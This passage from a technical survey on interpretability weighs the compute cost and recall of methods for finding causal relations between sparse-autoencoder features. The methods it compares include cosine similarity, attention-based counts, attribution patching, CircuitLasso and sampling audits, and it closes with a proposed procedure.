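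Comparing feature directions takes far less computation than ablating every feature, but it seems to miss most causal relations. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested this at one layer of Pythia-160M in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They trained separate dictionaries for the residual stream before the layer, the layer's MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. From 20 million tokens, they selected 262,735 triples, each with one feature from each dictionary, by requiring the features to co-occur often enough and scoring how much the first two together predicted the third.

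They then ablated the MLP feature in each triple. In 38,125 triples (14.5%), this changed the target by at least two of its standard deviations. This threshold may be low for targets that rarely fire. If a feature fires with an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.01, so a change of 0.02 would count as strong.

In 88% of the strong triples, neither of the first two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target's direction. A cutoff of 0.4 would still have missed 62% of them. Of the triples in which the MLP feature and the target had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% were strong, but these made up only 6% of all strong triples. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the 0.7 cutoff missed 54% of the strong ones.

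All these triples had passed a co-occurrence filter, so the experiment does not show how well similarity finds relations between features that never fire together. The "short" example suggests that similarity would often miss absorption, since the absorbing feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction it had absorbed.

### Influence carried by attention

Attention is the only route by which a feature at one token can influence a feature at another, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. For features in neighboring layers, they write the contribution of one attention head h as

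a_s a_t · (v_t · O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and the target, v_s and v_t are their directions, and V_h and O_h are the matrices that the head uses to read and write. The last factor is how strongly the target's token p_t attends to the source's token p_s. Nothing in the formula requires the two features to fire on the same token. It does contain the target's activation, so it assigns no contribution to a target that is off.

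The main example uses Claude 3.5 Haiku and the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". A feature for "Sally" fires on the first mention of the name, and features that make the model say "Sally" fire on the second "Aunt". The first feature causally affects the later ones, but a count of features that fire on the same token would not show this unless they also fired together elsewhere.

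Features also affect where a head attends. Before normalization, a head's attention score is

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_i · W v_j) + (terms for biases and errors)

where i runs over features at the attending token, j runs over features at the token it might attend to, and W is a matrix specific to the head. Each term is a product of two activations, so a feature can affect the score differently depending on which features fire at the other token.

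Kamath and colleagues tested this with interventions. On the "Sally" token, a feature for the names of aunts and uncles helps certain heads find the name. Removing this feature from the attention score calculation in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads made the model predict generic names of aunts instead. They needed less than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. In another prompt, the model correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to selected heads changed the answer to "No". The heads compare the color at one token with the banana at another, so the features involved don't have to fire together on any token.

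*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a case in which the model has to give the opposite of "large". Just five attention components carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features at token 5 to the answer "small" at token 8. Chanin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, ablating features at a word's own token after layer 17 had little effect on the first-letter task. By then, attention had moved the information to the final token.

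### Counting at several distances

We can screen for such relations by counting how often the target fires a given number of tokens after the source. The table compares the resources that several kinds of count require, assuming two layers that each have 100 active features per token.

| Count | Additions per token |
|---|---|
| Same token only | 10,000 |
| Distances of 0, 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 128 tokens | 90,000 |
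| Every distance from 0 to 255 tokens | 2,560,000 |
| Blocks of 256 tokens, with 5,000 different features active per layer | 98,000 |

Each distance also needs its own count matrix. For two layers of 131,000 features each, a full matrix takes about 69 gigabytes at four bytes per count, so nine distances take about 620 gigabytes. Block counts need only one matrix, but they ignore which feature fired first. The number of additions they take depends on how often the same features recur within a block. If every token in a block activated 100 new features, a block count would take as many additions as counting every distance.

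Counting each distance separately works best for relations with a fixed gap. In the "Sally" example, some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the next token, so a count at distance 1 should show this relation clearly. The distance from "Sally" to the second "Aunt" varies from text to text, which would spread the coincidences over many counts. A count over the whole sequence or block combines them.

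Counting over a wider window also picks up more pairs that merely share a topic. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a model's activations stay aligned with a feature's direction for longer in natural documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents. Two unrelated features can therefore coincide more often than they would if they were independent, at every distance within a document. The count at a long distance in the same documents is a better baseline for a short distance than the count expected under independence. If a target follows its source 500 times at distance 1 but only 5 times at distance 128, a shared topic is unlikely to explain the difference.

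Researchers could also compute v_i · W v_j for every pair of features from the weights alone. But a high value does not show that a head will attend from one feature's token to the other's, because tokens compete for attention and another may score higher. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method.

Block counts probably require the least work of any remedy, and they already exist for real dictionaries. But Li and colleagues compared their block counts with feature directions, not ablations, so it is unclear how many of the edges carried by attention a block-level screen would recover.

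## Testing budgets for dictionaries with millions of features

The remedies in the previous section add work to the counting stage, but interventions usually take far more compute than counting. The number of interventions needed depends on the relation being tested. Ablating one feature in a single run shows the change in every later feature, so the number of runs needed to find causal edges grows with the number of features. Testing for joint effects requires a separate run for each pair of features.

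The table gives the number of forward passes (runs of the model on one input) needed to test everything on 20 inputs. The sizes come from a small Gemma 2 dictionary, the dictionary in the LASSO pilot, the largest Gemma 3 dictionaries and the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Features | Passes for all single ablations | Pairs | Passes for all joint ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 330,000 | 134 million | 2.7 billion |
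| 131,000 | 2.6 million | 8.6 billion | 170 billion |
| 1 million | 20 million | 500 billion | 10 trillion |
| 30 million | 600 million | 450 trillion | 9 quadrillion |

### Compute times in the single-cell studies

Kendiukhov's selective run on Geneformer ablated 120 features on 200 cells each, which took 24,776 passes and 7.5 hours, or 1.1 seconds per pass. (His later paper lists the 7.5 hours as the time for 30 features, but 30 is the number per layer.) Passes starting at layer 0 took about 1.5 seconds, and passes starting at layer 15 took 0.7 seconds because fewer layers remained to run and encode. The 18,495 passes on scGPT, a smaller model, took 37 minutes.

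The exhaustive run ablated 4,065 features on 20 cells each. These 81,300 passes took 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max, or 0.78 seconds per pass. Kendiukhov writes that storing the results of the unablated passes reduced the time from about 20 days. The 20-day figure looks too high. The earlier run at layer 5 took 1.35 seconds per pass and apparently already reused unablated results, since it made only 200 passes beyond the 6,000 ablations. At that speed, the exhaustive run would have taken about 31 hours.

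Joint ablations took much longer for what they covered. Testing every combination of features in eight triplets took 6.5 hours. At 0.78 seconds per pass, ablating all 8.3 million pairs of the 4,065 features on 20 cells would take about four years.

For a million features, the same machine would need about six months to ablate each feature alone and 250,000 years to ablate every pair. A hundred such machines could finish the single ablations in two days. Other models and hardware would change these times, but testing every pair would still take 500,000 times as many passes as testing each feature alone.

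### Causal edges need few extra passes

Suppose a screen keeps the twenty most promising targets for each of a million source features. It discards 99.998% of the trillion pairs between two layers but does not reduce the number of forward passes, because the researcher still has to ablate every source.

The screen can still reduce the work of measuring the targets. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, computing the scores of a million later features takes about four billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as running a four-billion-parameter model on that token. With a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, the researcher could compute only the twenty scores of interest. With a TopK dictionary, the researcher has to compute all the scores to find the top k.

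A shorter list of pairs also needs a weaker correction for multiple testing. Suppose an ablation changes a target by half a standard deviation on average. Detecting this effect 80% of the time takes about 280 inputs per source with a Bonferroni correction for a trillion pairs, and about 185 with a correction for 20 million. With only 20 inputs per source and the stricter correction, a test would reliably detect only effects of nearly two standard deviations or more, so detecting small effects would take more passes than the table lists.

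The source feature also has to fire somewhere in the test inputs. If it fires in 2.5% of text blocks, a random sample of twenty blocks has only a 40% chance of including one where it fires. Researchers can choose suitable blocks using a list of where each feature fires, without needing a score for each pair of features.

Estimating recall is also much easier for causal edges than for joint effects. Ablating each of 300 randomly chosen sources on 20 inputs takes 6,000 passes and gives results for 300 million pairs, including those that the screen would discard. But the pairs are not independent, because a few sources have many more edges than others. In the exhaustive Geneformer map, 72 of the 4,065 sources have more than 1,000 edges. A random sample of 300 would include about five such sources, and the recall estimate could depend heavily on which ones.

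A screen therefore helps most with tests of joint effects. Keeping 50 million of 500 billion pairs reduces the work from 10 trillion passes to one billion.

### Precision depends on the base rate

How useful those billion passes are depends on how much more common joint effects are among the kept pairs than among all pairs. This ratio is the screen's enrichment:

enrichment = recall / (share of pairs kept)

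precision = base rate × enrichment

In the invented example at the start, the enrichment is 60% / 1% = 60, so the precision is 0.2% × 60 = 12%.

A screen that keeps 50 million of 500 billion pairs (0.01%) needs an enrichment of 9,000 to reach 90% recall. The table shows the precision at three base rates.

| Base rate | Related pairs | Enrichment 100 (recall 1%) | Enrichment 1,000 (recall 10%) | Enrichment 9,000 (recall 90%) |
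|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 million | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

At 20 passes per pair, finding one joint effect takes 200 passes if precision is 10% and 20,000 if it is 0.1%. A researcher can estimate precision before using the whole budget by testing a random sample of the kept pairs. If 100 of 1,000 sampled pairs show a joint effect, precision is about 10%, give or take two percentage points.

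If relations are common, the number of pairs the screen keeps limits its recall. At the 2.5% base rate that Kendiukhov found for causal edges in Geneformer, 12.5 billion pairs would be related, and 50 million kept pairs could include at most 0.4% of them. The base rate for joint effects in a large dictionary is unknown. It also depends on the threshold for counting an effect as a relation, so a researcher who finds too many relations for the budget can raise the threshold and look only for the strongest.

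### Auditing the discarded pairs

Suppose a researcher tests 3,000 randomly chosen discarded pairs and finds no joint effect. The researcher can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of discarded pairs have one. But with about 500 billion discarded pairs, the screen could still have missed up to about 500 million joint effects. Even if all 50 million kept pairs have joint effects, this test shows only that the screen's recall is at least 9%.

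To certify a recall of R, a researcher needs about

n = 3 × D × R / ((1 − R) × T)

clean tests, where D is the number of discarded pairs and T is the number of real ones among those kept. If all 50 million kept pairs are real, 90% recall allows 5.6 million misses among 500 billion discarded pairs, or one in 90,000. Certifying that takes about 270,000 clean tests.

At 20 inputs per pair, the audit adds only 5.4 million joint ablations to the billion for the kept pairs. If only 10% of the kept pairs are real, the same guarantee requires testing 2.7 million pairs. If only 1% are real, it requires testing 27 million, which takes about half as many ablations as the main experiment.

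Even a good screen can fail this audit. If its true recall is 99%, the 270,000 tests will find at least one missed pair 24% of the time. Finding one missed pair raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so certifying 90% recall would then take about 430,000 tests.

The causal test must also have a very low false-alarm rate. At the 3.7% rate calculated earlier for Kendiukhov's effect-size threshold with 20 cells, an audit of 270,000 pairs would produce about 10,000 false hits. The researcher would need to retest every hit on new inputs before counting it as a miss by the screen.

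### Making the audit smaller

When a researcher ablates features of one dictionary at a single token, two features can have a joint effect only if both fire there. Fixing the text in advance therefore makes the audit far smaller. A token with 100 active features has 4,950 co-firing pairs, so 200,000 such tokens have at most 990 million distinct co-firing pairs. All other pairs, at least 99.8% of the 500 billion, have a joint effect of exactly zero on this text. If the 50 million kept pairs are all real and come from the 990 million, about 500 tests of rejected co-firing pairs, with no joint effect found in any, are enough to certify 90% recall. At 10% precision, about 5,000 are needed. The guarantee applies only to this text, but the full audit of 270,000 pairs would also be limited to the inputs it used.

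Researchers can reduce the work further with stratified sampling, dividing the discarded pairs into groups by score and testing more pairs in groups where misses are likely. Suppose that among the 940 million discarded pairs that co-fire, 10 million lie just below the cutoff and 20% of those are related, while only one in 10,000 of the rest is. To estimate the total number of missed pairs with a standard error of 10%, a simple random sample would need about 45,000 tests. A stratified sample would need about 4,000, with 1,200 of them just below the cutoff. Researchers would most likely find no related pairs in the other 2,800 tests, which would put an upper bound of about a million on the misses among the remaining 930 million pairs.

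This advantage disappears when no test finds a missed pair. The upper bound on the number of missed pairs then depends on the group with the fewest tests for its size, so it is lowest when the researcher samples all groups in proportion to their size. Stratification helps estimate how many pairs a screen misses, but it can't replace tests of the pairs that seem least promising.

### Gradient-based screens

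Gradients offer another way to choose candidates. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study attribution as a screen for attention components and single neurons in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They score every component with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, then patch the components one at a time, starting with the highest score. Patching them all would be impractical in large models such as Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

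In tests by Kramár and colleagues, attribution found the most important components with fewer passes than any alternative, such as patching groups of components. False positives are a minor problem because patching reveals them. False negatives are the harder problem, as they are with a co-activation screen, and Kramár and colleagues identified two causes.

*Saturated attention* occurs when a head already places almost all its attention on one token. Small changes then have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would redirect the head. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model fixes this. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

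*Cancellation* occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If these are 1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. To prevent this, the method blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. Cancellation often depends on the prompt, so this correction helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts.

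AtP* is attribution with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues also provide a way to bound the effects it still misses. They patch random sets of components and compare the average effect of the sets that include a given component with that of the sets that don't. From the difference, they calculate how large the component's effect could plausibly be. The bound is the largest such value among the unselected components. In one of their examples, the bound located the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where AtP* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they patched more sets.

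This bound limits the size of the largest missed effect, while the audit above limits the number of missed pairs, so a researcher looking only for strong effects may prefer the bound. The method assumes that the effects of components are roughly additive, so it can't bound joint effects, which are departures from additivity.

### Gradients for pairs

Attribution cannot screen for joint effects directly. Because its gradients are fixed, its estimate for two features together is always the sum of the separate estimates. One way around this is to ablate feature i in the running model and then compute the attribution of every other feature. For two features in the same dictionary,

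estimated joint effect = (attribution of j with i ablated) − (attribution of j in the normal run)

With 100 active features at a token, this method takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, instead of one forward pass for each of the 4,950 pairs. It resembles the way Gong and colleagues found backup heads. Using it to screen dictionary features is only a suggestion, and its accuracy would need testing. It would probably make the same errors as attribution when attention is saturated.

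Gradients save little compute over ablation when a researcher wants every causal edge. One ablation shows the effects of one source on all targets, while one backward pass estimates the effects of all sources on one target. With 100 active features on each side, each method takes about 100 passes per token. The backward pass is the better choice for explaining only a few targets.

Marks and colleagues reduce the number of pairs differently. They first discard features with little estimated effect on the model's output, then estimate the edges among the rest:

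edge effect ≈ (slope of the output in d) × (slope of d in u) × (change in u)

where u is the earlier feature and d is the later one. The middle factor covers only the direct path from u to d, with all intermediate features held fixed. An edge in this sense therefore also requires that d affects the output, unlike a causal edge as defined at the start.

On subject–verb agreement, about 500 nodes accounted for most of Gemma 2 2B's performance, and these form only about 125,000 pairs. A node is a feature or an error term, usually at one token position, and the evaluation left the earliest third of the model intact. But selecting nodes this way tends to discard features that can replace each other, so it is especially likely to miss their joint effects.

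Marks and colleagues correct the underestimates early in the network with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the original activation and its replacement. They must repeat this for each part of the model that depends on an earlier part. With 26 layers and three dictionaries per layer, this takes about 780 gradient computations per input instead of one.

Later work has changed how researchers compute the scores more than what they measure. RelP (2025) replaces ordinary gradients with rules for passing relevance backward through the model. Like attribution, it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Edge Pruning (2024) trains a mask that switches connections on and off, and has run on a model with 13 billion parameters. It needs one trainable number per candidate connection, so it would need a trillion for the connections between two dictionaries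 of a million features each.

### Circuits learned from recordings

CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), searches for circuits in recorded activations, without interventions or gradients. It predicts each later feature from all the earlier ones with the same penalized regression as in the LASSO pilot, and the earlier features with nonzero coefficients become that feature's sources. Layer order determines the direction of each edge.

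Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain known circuits. The method averaged 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 33.7 for attribution and 49.1 for attribution with integrated gradients. They describe its accuracy as comparable to that of integrated gradients, but all three methods missed many connections. The counts for the 16 artificial cases imply the following rates.

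| | CircuitLasso | Attribution | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True connections per case | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Missed per case | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| False connections per case | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 43% | 33% | 50% |

CircuitLasso makes 2.3 errors per case, compared with the 3.3 that a method reporting no connections would make. Yin and colleagues consider false connections generally more harmful than missed ones. In a screen, missed connections are more harmful, because the later causal test removes false connections but cannot recover missed ones. A weaker penalty would therefore suit a screen better, although the results don't show how much it would improve recall.

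Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to dictionaries of 32,768 features in each layer of GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences. They averaged each feature's activation over a sentence, so the regression can link features that fire on different tokens, but it can also link features that merely appear in the same sentences. They describe one link, from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", as spurious. There are fewer sentences than candidate source features, which makes it hard to separate sources that often occur together.

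The amount of computation grows with the square of the dictionary size. For the same number of sentences, a million features per layer would take over 900 times as much computation as 32,768, and storing all the coefficients for one pair of layers would take four terabytes. At that size, the calculation would need a first screen to limit the candidates for each target, as in the LASSO pilot.

In another test, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for removing gender bias from a classifier on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908 seconds for the intervention-based method. But CircuitLasso only had to predict one label from the features of one layer, so its running time grows only in proportion to the dictionary's size, and the result is weak evidence of how long it would take to find pairs of related features.

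The next table compares these screens with co-activation counts and with the scores that multiply connection weights by co-activation.

| Screen | Main cost | Relations it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation counts | One forward pass per text, plus 5,000 to 10,000 additions per token | Suppression and, with same-token counts, effects carried by attention |
| Weights times co-activation | The same, plus one weight per co-firing pair | Suppression and indirect effects |
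| Attribution | Two forward passes and one backward pass per input | Saturated attention, cancelling effects and all joint effects |
| AtP* | Attribution, plus up to two forward passes and one backward pass per layer | All joint effects and some cancelling effects |
| Feature filter with integrated gradients | Ten gradient computations for each successive part of the model | Features that can replace each other |
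| CircuitLasso | One forward pass per text, plus a regression that grows with the square of the dictionary | Weak or rare effects, and sources that closely resemble others |

### A proposed procedure for joint effects

A researcher could combine these methods as follows, though no one has tested the whole procedure. The numbers are for a dictionary of a million features with 100 active per token, ablations at single tokens, and one outcome, such as the log-probability of the correct next word.

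1. Choose 200,000 tokens of the kind of text that the results should cover, and fix the smallest joint effect that counts. Record the active features at each token. At most 990 million pairs co-fire, and the exclusion rule removes all the others.

2. Ablate each active feature at each token separately, and compute the attributions of the other active features after each ablation. This takes 20 million forward and 20 million backward passes. It gives the single effects exactly and an estimate of the joint effect for every co-firing pair. The same runs can also record changes in later features, which gives the causal edges.

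3. Make one list of the pairs with the largest estimated joint effects and another of the pairs with the highest co-activation scores in a much larger body of text. Test 1,000 random pairs from each list with real joint ablations, on tokens where both features fire. Spend most of the remaining budget on the list with the higher precision.

4. Draw a random audit sample from the co-firing pairs on neither list, with additional tests just below the cutoffs. Set the sample size before looking at any results, using the precision measured in step 3.

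5. Retest every relation found in the audit on new text. Report the estimated number of missed pairs with its upper bound, separately for strong and weak effects.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so step 2 is equivalent to 60 million forward passes. That is 6% of the computation needed to test 50 million pairs on 20 tokens each.

The procedure would still miss backup features that don't fire in the normal run, joint effects between features in different layers, and pairs that fire together only in other kinds of text. Step 3 would also show whether co-activation scores are useful for more than ruling out pairs that never fire together. If high-scoring pairs have joint effects no more often than randomly chosen co-firing pairs, the researcher can drop the scores and use the recordings only for that exclusion.
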